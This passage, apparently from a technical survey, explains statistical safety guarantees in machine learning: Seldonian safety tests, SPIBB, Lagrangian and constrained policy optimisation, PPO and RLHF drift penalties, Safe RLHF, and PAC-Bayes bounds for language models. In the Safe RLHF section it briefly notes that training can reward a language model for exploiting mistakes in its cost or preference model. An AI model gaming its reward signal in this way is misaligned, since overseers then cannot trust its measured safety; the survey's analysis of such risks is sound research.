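| Exact binomial | 38 | about 4 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| Student's t-test (approximate) | 39 | about 6 percent | over 99.9 percent |

A filter that loses 2 percent of genuine mail is well within the limit, yet the office would reject it 98 times in 100 if it used Hoeffding's inequality. The office would need about 10,400 test messages before a filter with a measured loss of 3.8 percent could pass. It asked for a test with an error rate of 5 percent, but Hoeffding's inequality gives it one with an error rate of less than a billionth.

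Conservatism is therefore a weaker explanation for low adoption than it first appears. When harm is a simple count, a better test removes most of the conservatism and keeps the guarantee. The t-test does nearly as well in this case and exceeds its permitted error rate only slightly. Conservatism remains a problem when harm is an average of importance-weighted returns, because no equally simple exact test exists for those averages. Thomas and colleagues expected inequalities tighter than Hoeffding's to make their methods return solutions more often.

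### What to do with "no solution found"

The proof treats returning nothing as harmless, so an algorithm that never returns anything would satisfy the formula. A method can therefore meet the guarantee without being useful. δ limits how often the algorithm approves a bad candidate, but nothing limits how often it refuses a good one, and both errors harm the company using it.

Returning nothing is harmless only if something acceptable is already in place. An insulin pump can keep its current settings, and a website its current policy. A university that predicts grades with a biased formula would keep using it. A company launching its first product has nothing to fall back on, and Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable if a decision must be made.

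The developer also cannot tell from the message why the algorithm returned no solution. There may be too little data, the inequality may be too loose, or the candidate may be badly chosen. It may also be impossible to meet the user's requirements. For instance, if two groups of applicants differ in average performance, no predictor can give both groups the same average prediction and the same average error. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a developer who guesses wrong may spend months collecting data that does not help.

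Collecting new test data is the cleanest response. A company can also plan several attempts on the same data if it sets the number in advance. With five planned attempts, the office would test each filter at 99 percent confidence, and the binomial threshold would fall only from 38 lost messages to 34. Unplanned retries are dangerous because nobody has adjusted the threshold for them, and a team with a launch date has a strong incentive to make them.

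Supporters say the algorithm is meant to return nothing when the evidence is weak. Thomas and colleagues argue that having too little data does not justify using a method without guarantees. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page by researchers on the project, adds that if users can define harm and choose the confidence level, the algorithm must be able to report that it could not do what they asked. This is a good answer for a company whose data cannot distinguish a safe candidate from a harmful one, because any honest analysis would leave that company in doubt. It does not apply to the spam filter that Hoeffding's inequality rejects, because the same 1,000 messages contain enough evidence to approve the filter.

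### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

The safety test accepts or rejects a whole policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed making the choice separately for each situation and action. Its algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each action appears in the data for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. It can adjust the probabilities of the other actions to improve on the old policy.

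Suppose a health app has four messages, and in a certain situation its current policy sends them 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time. If the data contain too few examples of the fourth message, SPIBB leaves it at 5 percent and moves the other 95 percent to whichever of the remaining three has the best estimated value. SPIBB has no final test that could reject the result, but if every count is below the threshold, it returns the old policy. If it makes changes, the new policy may still be worse than the old one, and the guarantee only limits how much worse, with a chosen probability.

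Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each experiment on small problems and examined the average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes. In those cases, ordinary reinforcement learning often produced disastrous policies because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB mostly stayed at or above the old policy's level. The safety tests of two rival methods failed every time, so the team reported how those methods' policies performed without the tests. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but made little progress on small data sets. Its best setting in the comparison was a δ of 0.9, which nominally allows the algorithm to be wrong nine times in ten, so its near-safety is another sign of how cautious such bounds can be.

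Laroche and colleagues' best-performing variant allows the new policy to reduce the probability of a rarely seen action, but never to raise it. In the app, the fourth message could fall below 5 percent if the few examples looked bad. The proof of safety no longer holds with this change, but in most of their experiments the variant was both safer and more effective than the version with the proof.

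Another relaxation led to a false claim. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a sliding scale, so that the less data an action had, the less its probability could change. They called the result provably safe, and two later works repeated the claim. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the proof relied on an assumption that fails in very simple cases. (Two of the four researchers worked at Siemens, and they had industrial problems such as the control of gas turbines in mind.)

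The assumption was that the uncertainty about the next step is never much greater than the uncertainty about the present one. If a situation leads with equal probability to any of n others, its records divide among them, so each successor has about one nth of the data and the uncertainty grows by a factor of about √n. When the method gives substantial weight to future rewards, two successors are enough to violate the assumption. Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding a condition on the new policy. The repaired version performed almost as well as the original, though a variant with no guarantee again performed best.

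They then asked how much data the valid guarantees need to be of any use. For the original SPIBB, the new policy's value falls short of the old one's by at most

(4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the threshold on the count, V is the largest possible value, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions. The discount factor γ states how much a reward loses in weight with each step of delay. At the usual setting of 0.95, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the bound by 20, and the necessary count grows with the square of that.

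The test problem was a boat on a river with 25 positions and 5 actions, where the reward rises as the boat gets closer to a waterfall. The old policy scored about 29.5, random paddling 20.7 and the best possible policy 43.1. Scholl and colleagues asked for a guarantee that the new policy would lose no more than 8 points, which means scoring at least about 21.5, barely above random paddling. To give that guarantee, SPIBB would have needed a threshold of 1,832,114, meaning that the data had to contain that many examples of an action in a position before SPIBB could change anything there. In their performance tests, a threshold of 7 had worked best.

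They left SPIBB out of the final comparison for this reason. The table shows the two forms of the repaired algorithm and DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action's value and assumes the values are normally distributed. The first figure in each cell is the average score over the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs, and the one in brackets is the guaranteed minimum.

| Steps of data | Repaired algorithm, Hoeffding | Repaired algorithm, empirical Bernstein | DUIPI |
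|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 (21.5) | 29.7 (21.5) | 29.7 (26.5) |
| 100,000 | 30.4 (21.5) | 30.9 (21.5) | 30.1 (29.5) |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 (21.5) | 35.4 (21.5) | 38.0 (37.6) |

With 10,000 steps, which is a lot for 25 positions, none of the methods improved noticeably on the old policy. With a million steps, DUIPI had a high score and a tight bound, but that bound depends on several approximations. All the bounds held in every run, although the researchers had allowed them to fail in 1 percent. Scholl and colleagues concluded that the need for huge amounts of data limits the use of these guarantees for now. Applying them to a real turbine would be even harder, because its state varies continuously and these proofs cover only a finite number of states.

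SPIBB also requires access to the old policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, point out that in crop management or drug trials this policy is often a person's unwritten judgement. They estimated it from the data, proved a guarantee relative to the true policy and lost little performance. This makes SPIBB easier to apply but does not tighten its bounds.

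### Reception

Companies were involved in this research from the start. Adobe, whose researchers had worked on the 2015 algorithm, helped fund the work in *Science* with a gift, and researchers at Microsoft and Siemens worked on the methods that preserve the old policy. None of these papers reports a trial on real users or equipment. The *Science* paper was accepted almost three years after it was first submitted in November 2016.

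The method's creators aimed first at other researchers. In UMass Amherst's announcement of the paper, *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas said there was "massive room for improvement" and called on others to develop better algorithms. The university described the existing algorithms as "surprisingly simple" and said that the goal was not to promote them in particular. Researchers responded with papers that adapted the method to changing conditions, to training data corrupted by an attacker, and to models that must stay fair when they move to a city with a different population. Others produced machine-checked proofs of the guarantees.

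In *Seldonian Toolkit*, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues presented software engineers with a free toolkit that lets users type in a constraint, train a model under it and estimate how much data a given limit would require. This helps with the problem of unexplained refusals. The toolkit does not support random forests or support vector machines, two common choices for business data. In its tutorial on fair lending, UMass Amherst uses the t-test and notes that the resulting algorithms are technically quasi-Seldonian, so a company that followed the tutorial would have an approximate guarantee.

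With the toolkit, Seldonian algorithms reach the second grade of adoption. The toolkit's home page, UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists the follow-up research but no companies that use the software, and there appears to be no public record of industrial users elsewhere.

Later researchers treat the framework as a standard point of comparison. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) shares its aim of turning a user's risk tolerance directly into a constraint, but notes that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solution it trained and cannot regulate a model that somebody else trained. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2019. The safety test alone can be applied to such a model, since it needs only the model's behaviour on reserved data. But the test can only accept or reject, and a company that bought its model from a supplier may have no other candidate to submit.

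## Constrained training and the loss of its guarantee

A safety test checks a limit after training, whereas constrained learning builds the limit into the training. Its standard form in reinforcement learning, the constrained Markov decision process, can be written as:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit on that cost. The cost is a separate score that the developer defines, such as 1 for each collision. In both totals, later steps usually count for less, according to the discount factor γ.

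A developer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each collision. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) objects that nobody knows the right penalty in advance, a problem that also applied to the grade predictions. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had already shown how sensitive the results can be to this choice. With a penalty of 1, a simulated four-legged robot violated its safety constraint by a wide margin, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

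### How a multiplier enforces the limit

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. Suppose that a warehouse robot may bump into shelves at most twice an hour on average. Faster driving delivers more parcels but causes more bumps, and a policy with x bumps an hour earns a reward of 8x − x². Without a limit, the best policy has four bumps an hour. The method puts a price ν, called the multiplier, on each bump and repeats two steps:

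1. Train the policy to maximise the reward minus ν times the number of bumps.
2. Measure the bumps and replace ν with ν + α × (bumps − 2), or with zero if the result is negative.

The penalty ν therefore rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it. In this example, the best policy for a given ν results in 4 − ν/2 bumps an hour. The table shows the first five rounds for two values of the step size α.

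| Round | Price (α = 1) | Bumps per hour (α = 1) | Price (α = 3) | Bumps per hour (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 2.13 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

Both versions approach a penalty of 4 and two bumps an hour. With the small step, the robot exceeds the limit in every round. With the large step, it alternates between too many bumps and needless caution. Real training is less regular, because the algorithm only partly retrains the policy in each round and estimates the bumps from a limited number of runs.

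### When the limit holds

Some guarantees in constrained learning only ensure that the policy respects the limit once training has converged. The robot in the table would meet such a guarantee despite breaking the limit in every round. This may be good enough if all the training takes place in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real warehouse needs the limit to hold at every training step.

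Neither promise covers the risk that the recorded data are misleading. A policy that averages 1.9 bumps in the recorded runs may average 2.3 in the long run. Only a guarantee that holds with high probability on new data covers that risk, and a safety test provides one.

Gu and colleagues also list a form of the problem in which a run's total cost must stay within the limit with at least a chosen probability. That probability is part of the constraint, like the share of mail a spam filter is allowed to lose, and is not a confidence level.

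### What constrained learning theory proves

*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) shows when training for ordinary prediction under limits can come with a guarantee on new data. Its definition requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model comes within ε of the lowest error possible under the limits and exceeds no limit on an average by more than ε. With an ε of 0.01, a spam filter trained to lose at most 1 percent of genuine mail could therefore lose 2 percent, unless the developer tightens the limit in advance.

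Their first theorem is encouraging. If an algorithm can learn a class of models without limits, it can also learn that class with limits, and the amount of data it needs grows in the same way, in proportion to

(h + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where h, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns the class can fit. For large neural networks this is little comfort. With h at one million and ε at 0.01, the expression comes to ten billion examples, before multiplication by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

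The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can find the best model within the limits. For a neural network, even finding one that satisfies them may be difficult, so Chamon and Ribeiro turned to multipliers. Their second theorem shows that solving the multiplier version of the problem still produces a model that nearly meets the limits, at some loss of accuracy. This theorem requires the measures of error and harm to be convex, which rules out a plain count of discarded messages, so the developer would have to limit a smoother substitute.

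The third theorem covers an actual algorithm, which alternates between training the model and updating the multipliers. The theorem assumes nearly perfect training at every update, and it bounds the sum of the error and the multiplier-weighted violations, but not the violations separately. Full training at every update took too much computation for the experiments, so Chamon and Ribeiro updated the multipliers after each pass through the data. They acknowledge that the convergence guarantee no longer holds with this change.

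Constrained training worked well even without its guarantee. In one experiment, a small network learned to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Reversing the recorded gender changed about 8 percent of its predictions on test data when it was trained without a limit, and fewer than 1 percent when it was trained with one. A developer could recover a guarantee for such a model by running a safety test on held-out data. Theorists still use the 2020 definition, for example in *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which deals with limits on individual cases instead of averages.

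### From a proved penalty to clipping

The most widely used algorithms in modern reinforcement learning are derived from a proof about safe policy updates. In that proof, harm means a drop in the policy's own score, the same narrow definition that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015.

An algorithm that switches to whatever policy looks best can make matters worse, because its estimates are wrong in some situations. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed moving only part of the way. Their new policy follows the proposed one with probability α and the old one otherwise. They proved that the score cannot fall if

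α = (1 − γ) × A / 4R

where R is the largest possible reward per step and A is the proposed policy's average advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than the old policy's in the situations that the old policy reaches. If γ is 0.99 and A is a tenth of R, then α is 0.00025. The new policy would follow the proposal in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain would be about 0.1 percent of the highest possible score.

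Mixtures of policies are awkward to use with neural networks. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that the 2002 method still has no version for such approximations that keeps the guarantee at every step. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any policy that chooses actions at random. Instead of α, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero if they are identical:

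J(new) ≥ L(new) − (4εγ / (1 − γ)²) × KL

L(new) is the score predicted for the new policy by assuming it reaches the same situations as the old one, ε is the largest advantage of any action, and KL is the largest divergence between the two policies in any situation. An algorithm that always maximises the right-hand side can never lower the true score.

When the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty is 39,600ε times the divergence. The predicted gain is at most about 141ε times the square root of the divergence. The formula can therefore guarantee an improvement only if the divergence is below about 0.000013. If a policy chooses evenly between two actions, that limit lets the probability of one action rise from 50 percent to about 50.25 percent. Achiam and colleagues' experiments used a divergence of 0.01, which allows a rise to about 57 percent.

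"Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) says that the penalty used in the proof would make the steps "very small", so its practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty. TRPO instead limits the divergence to a value that the developer picks. The limit applies to the average over situations, not the maximum, because a separate constraint for every situation would be impractical. The paper claims only that TRPO "tends to" improve the policy at each step.

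TRPO was still complicated to run. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the constraint with a simpler method called clipping. The paper's algorithm, PPO, divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, which is the importance weight of a single decision. If the old probability was 50 percent, training gives credit for raising it as far as 60 percent if the action was good, or lowering it as far as 40 percent if it was bad, but no extra credit for going further.

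On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, clipping at 20 percent scored 0.82. The best KL penalty scored 0.74, despite being closer to the proof, and training with neither scored −0.39. However, the developers tuned the settings of both methods on these same tasks.

Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy beyond the clipping range but does not prevent it. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that an update can carry the policy arbitrarily far past that range. *Mirror Learning* (2022) also finds that PPO fails to constrain the size of its updates, yet works on a wide variety of tasks. Theorists have since proved that an idealised version of PPO steadily improves the reward, but their result does not limit any harm separate from it.

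### The drift penalty in language models

A KL penalty returned when developers began to train language models on human preferences. In this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used PPO for this and subtracted a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

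training reward = predicted preference − β × ln(p_new / p_ref)

The probabilities are those that the model in training and a frozen copy from before this stage assign to the answer. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that had become 100 times as likely lost about 0.09 points.

The drift penalty resembles the one in the 2015 bound, but it measures how far the model has moved from a fixed starting point, because the preference predictions become unreliable for answers unlike those that people rated. The 2015 penalty instead compares each policy with its immediate predecessor, so that every update improves the score. Developers choose β by experiment. The 2015 formula could not supply it, because language-model training usually does not discount later steps, and the formula gives an infinite penalty when γ is 1.

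Several developers of reasoning models have since dropped the drift penalty. DeepSeek kept it for R1 in January 2025. Two months later, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, a recipe that removed it, arguing that long reasoning training is supposed to take the model far from its starting point. Mistral's Magistral also removed it, and both recipes loosened the upper clipping limit. Another argument for dropping the penalty is that in mathematics and code a program can check the answer, so there is no preference model to exploit. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 describes a penalty whose strength depends on the subject and may be zero for mathematics. The largest American laboratories publish too little about their training for outsiders to know whether they still use the penalty.

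Constrained training techniques spread because they made training stable. Each simplification departed further from the proof, but the results were as good or better. PPO builds on research into guaranteed improvement, but it gives developers no such guarantee.

### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues applied the same theory to a separate cost. They derived an update that provably keeps the cost within the limit at every training step, but found that its steps would be too small, as in 2015. Their practical algorithm, CPO, uses a trust region (a cap on the KL divergence) instead. If an update still breaks the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

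They proved a bound on the worst case for an idealised form of this update, which solves each step exactly:

J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2K) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

K is the cap on the divergence, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any situation. With the paper's settings of γ = 0.995 and K = 0.01, the permitted excess over the cost limit is about 5,600ε. The limit was 10 in the task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle. If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 200, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes 0.034.

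In simulation, CPO did much better than its bound guaranteed. It held the cost close to the limit in all the tasks, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly overshot or overcorrected, though it usually settled within the limit in the end. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the Lagrangian method safe in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce its reward.

Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) reversed the ranking with a harder test. It measures whether programs stay within safety constraints while they learn. In each of its 18 simulated environments, a robot must complete a task while avoiding hazards, and the layout changes at random in every episode. Ray and colleagues, who included the lead developer of CPO, compared CPO with versions of TRPO and PPO that used a simple Lagrange multiplier. They reported that CPO "performs poorly" by comparison. Approximation errors kept it from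 fully meeting the limit in almost all the environments. The Lagrangian versions came much closer to the limit but gave up a large part of the reward.

CPO broke its limits more than the Lagrangian method did, even though CPO has a proof covering every training step and the Lagrangian method's guarantee applies only at convergence. The proof is valid, but it applies to an update that CPO only approximates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) instead improved the Lagrangian method by making its multiplier respond to the current excess over the limit and how fast that excess is changing, as well as to the accumulated excess.

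Ray and colleagues also recommended measuring the average cost over all of training. Many later benchmarks report only the reward and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024). Such benchmarks cannot show whether a method stayed within its cost limit during training.

### Separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University published in 2023, brought the Lagrangian method to language models. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness in one preference score. Dai and colleagues had people judge the two separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They maximised expected reward while using a multiplier to keep expected cost below a limit. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their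 evaluation prompts fell from about 53 percent to 2.5 percent.

These figures are measurements, without a bound at a chosen confidence level. The limit applies to the average of the cost model's scores, so many very harmless answers can offset a few harmful ones. The cost model can also misjudge an answer, and training then rewards the language model for finding such mistakes. (A later extension adds a high-confidence test.)

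Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, object to the expense of relabelling data and retraining the model. They leave the model's weights unchanged and learn a boundary between safe and unsafe regions in its internal activations. If the activations start to cross the boundary while the model is answering, their software pushes them back. With this method, attacks on three small models succeeded less often, and the models kept their scores on a general knowledge test. But the boundary classified only 84 to 91 percent of test examples correctly, depending on the model, so staying inside it does not guarantee a safe answer.

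### Constrained methods in products

Advertising budgets are the clearest case of constrained training in routine use. An advertiser wants as many valuable clicks as possible within a fixed budget. Pacing software lowers the advertiser's bids when spending runs ahead of schedule and raises them when it falls behind. Balseiro and Gur (2019) analysed a pacing rule of this kind, which updates a multiplier to estimate the value of money to the advertiser. The platform knows exactly what it has spent and can stop bidding when the budget is gone, so it doesn't need a statistical bound on the total.

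In recommendation, Cai and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for the video app Kuaishou to maximise viewing time while keeping up likes, shares and other responses. They tested it on live users, so the work is graded as a trial. The limits on those responses protected secondary business goals and had no confidence level.

Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization library lets developers train classifiers under limits on error rates, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for each group of users. In related work, Cotter and colleagues (2019) trained the model on one set of data and used another to update the multipliers, which set the penalty for breaking each limit, so that the limits would be more likely to hold for new cases. This uses the central idea of the safety test, but the library returns a model even when the evidence that it meets the limits is weak.

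These systems use constrained learning to balance quantities that the company can measure easily and correct quickly. A multiplier suits that purpose because it keeps adjusting as conditions change. Rare or irreversible harms produce too few measurements to guide that adjustment.

### The gap on real robots

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) at the California Institute of Technology have tried to combine a high-probability guarantee with PPO on real machines. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes their algorithm, which starts each update from the direction that would most improve the reward, then makes the smallest change to that direction that should keep the policy within its limit. The algorithm estimates these directions from simulated runs, so the theorem allows for errors in the estimates. If the starting policy is safe, then with a chosen probability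 every later policy stays within a margin of the limit, and the margin shrinks as the estimates improve.

They trained policies in simulation and ran them without further training on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits such as a minimum height for its body, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. In simulation, the policies broke their limits far less often than ordinary PPO and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

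Mestres and colleagues state that the experiments did not meet the theorem's conditions on the number of runs and the size of the steps. The condition on runs is hard to meet because the number required grows with the number of adjustable values in the policy. For a policy with 100,000 such values, an error tolerance of 0.1 and gradient estimates whose components never exceed 1, a 95 percent guarantee over 1,000 updates would need about 460 million runs for each update. At ten seconds a run, that is more than 140 years of simulated experience per update.

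The theorem's margin also depends on biases in PPO's estimates, for which the team has no tight bounds. They describe the resulting guarantees as loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

The limit also changed between theory and experiment. The team wanted to cap the probability of any violation during a run, but training on that quantity tended to stall, perhaps because a run only counts as safe or unsafe as a whole. They limited a running cost instead and proved that, without discounting, respecting this limit keeps the probability of a violation below the chosen cap. Discounting worked better in practice but weakens this result. For a run of 500 steps with the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, the proved cap on the probability of a violation is about 30 times the intended one. A developer who aimed for violations in at most 1 percent of runs would have proof only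 that they occur in at most about 30 percent.

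## Why error bounds for neural networks often say nothing

PAC-style certification starts from a finished model instead of guiding its training. Its classical form, a generalisation bound, gives an upper limit on the model's error rate on new cases without using any data held back from training. The bound is the model's error rate on its training examples plus a penalty, added because a model can fit those examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. For large neural networks, the penalty is often many times the highest possible error rate.

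### How a model's size enters the bound

The compression form of the bound is the easiest to calculate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

Here m is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from the same source as the future cases. C is the model's description length, the number of bits that a decoding program chosen in advance needs to rebuild the model exactly.

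The formula comes from dividing δ among candidates, as a careful developer does when testing several models on the same reserved data. If a model is chosen before anyone sees the examples, the probability that its true error exceeds its measured error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²), by Hoeffding's inequality. But training picks a model because it does well on these examples, so the bound has to cover every model that training could have produced, and each gets a share of δ. A model with a description of C bits gets δ × 2^(−C), so a ten-bit model gets about a thousandth of δ. The shares add up to at most δ if no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to the model's share and solving for t gives the square root in the formula.

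Suppose a company trains a network with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 500,000 examples and wants 95 percent confidence. The table shows the penalty for a model of that size and for some much shorter descriptions.

| What the description holds | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters at 16 bits each | 64 billion | about 210 |
| The answers to 500,000 yes-or-no questions | 500,000 | 0.59 |
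| A file of 1.8 kilobytes | 14,400 | 0.10 |
| A file of 26 bytes | 208 | 0.012 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound with a penalty of 210 gives no information about it. To reduce the penalty to 0.1, the company would have to fit the whole network into less than 2 kilobytes, about half a page of plain text.

The bound is this severe because a model of 500,000 bits can memorise the answers to 500,000 yes-or-no questions. Such a model makes no errors in training but may do no better than a coin toss on new cases, so no valid bound can promise an error rate below 0.5 for every model of that size. The network in the example has room to memorise its training data more than 100,000 times over. Networks of this kind still tend to do well on new cases, which a bound that depends only on their size cannot take into account. The VC dimension in Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem leads to the same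 problem.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes is the general version of this argument. Before seeing the training data, the developer chooses a prior, P, which spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible models. After training, a second distribution, the posterior Q, puts most of its probability on models that fit the data. A common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

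average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m)

The KL divergence measures how far the posterior is from the prior. If the posterior puts all its probability on one model, and the prior gave that model a probability of 2^(−C), the divergence equals C ln 2. The formula then matches the compression form apart from a small logarithmic term.

A poor prior loosens the bound but leaves it valid, as long as the developer chose the prior without looking at the training data. The theorem also holds for every posterior at once, so the developer can train the model in any way.

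Using a distribution helps because most networks don't need exact weights. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the posterior can cover that whole range, and the weight's later digits don't add to the penalty. Dziugaite and Roy used this idea in 2017 to calculate an informative bound for a network with about 470,000 weights. The network had learned from 55,000 images to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Starting from the trained weights, they searched for the posterior that made the bound as small as possible. Its divergence from the prior was equivalent to about 7,400 bits, whereas the weights take up about 15 million. The bound was 16.1 percent, and the randomised network's error on test images was 3.4 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for the original network.

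That bound applies to a network whose weights are randomly redrawn for each prediction, while products normally use one fixed network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that many later bounds have the same restriction, and that others require compressing the model first. The guarantee then covers the modified network, not the one the developer trained.

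Useful bounds were much harder to obtain for larger problems. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports on a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, trained on about 1.2 million images and compressed with standard engineering tools. Its certified maximum error was 96.5 percent, only slightly better than the 99.9 percent error of random guessing. The paper calls such bounds "far from tight" and estimates that the network would have to shrink to about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size achieved, for the bound to be useful in practice. At that size, the compression formula would give a bound of about 37 percent for a network with a training error of 10 percent and a true error of 30 percent. By 2022, Lotfi and co-authors had reached a bound of 40.9 percent on the same image collection with a different network.

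### Bounds for language models

Language models have far more parameters, but they also learn from far more text. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and co-authors produced the first informative bounds for such models, with up to 849 million parameters. They kept the description of the trained model short by training only a small set of numbers and using a fixed procedure to compute the changes to all the weights from them. They counted each document as one example because separate documents, unlike neighbouring words, can be treated as independent draws.

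The follow-up paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), lists the drawbacks of this approach. Even a large collection has a limited number of documents, so the bounds are loose unless the researchers compress the model severely. That compression changes how they have to train it. The resulting models write poor text, so even informative bounds for them may reveal little about models that write well.

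Lotfi and co-authors therefore changed the unit of data to the token, a word or fragment of a word. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bits each, the square root in the compression formula is about 311 with 500,000 examples and about 0.22 with a trillion. Tokens depend on the text before them, so the team replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a related one that compares each prediction error with its expected value given the earlier text. The resulting bounds were informative for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which Meta had released for general use, with much milder compression.

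However, the new bound covers only how well the model would predict other possible next tokens after the passages in its training text, whereas a company wants to know how the model will handle new documents. The bound also measures only prediction error, and a model that predicts text very well can still give dangerous advice when a user asks for it.

### A bound for models trained to reason

Most companies adapt an existing language model instead of training one from scratch, and the compression formula gives a much smaller penalty for a small change than for a whole model. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a description length of about 312 bits. If a company chose that prompt by its results on 10,000 examples, the penalty would be only about 0.10. The pretrained model adds nothing to the penalty because it is part of the decoding program.

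In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) applied this principle to the main method for training models to reason. In that method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the correct attempts. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and counted only the changes their training made to it.

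Those changes still had to be tiny. In a blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu and colleagues explain that even a minimal standard adapter (a small set of added weights that changes a frozen model's behaviour) would be more than 500 times too large. They reached the necessary size in three steps:

1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using a standard adapter with no limit on its size.
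2. They trained a student with 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied feedback on every token.
3. They rounded the student's numbers to five levels and compressed the result to less than 1 kilobyte.

The theorem permits the large teacher because the bound depends only on the final model, so developers can use any number of parameters while searching for a good policy. Zhu and colleagues tried ten different numbers of rounding levels and added four bits to the description length to identify the one they used, so the proof accounts for that choice.

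A second difficulty was that a language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the process so that all the randomness comes from numbers drawn outside the model. Those numbers and the prompt together determine the answer, so the usual proof applies. Their formula adds a further penalty because they could measure only a limited number of answers, 64 for each of 4,096 training prompts.

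The table shows the size of each student's changes and the total penalty the formula gives at 95 percent confidence. The total includes about 2 percentage points to allow for measuring accuracy on only a sample of the prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
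| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

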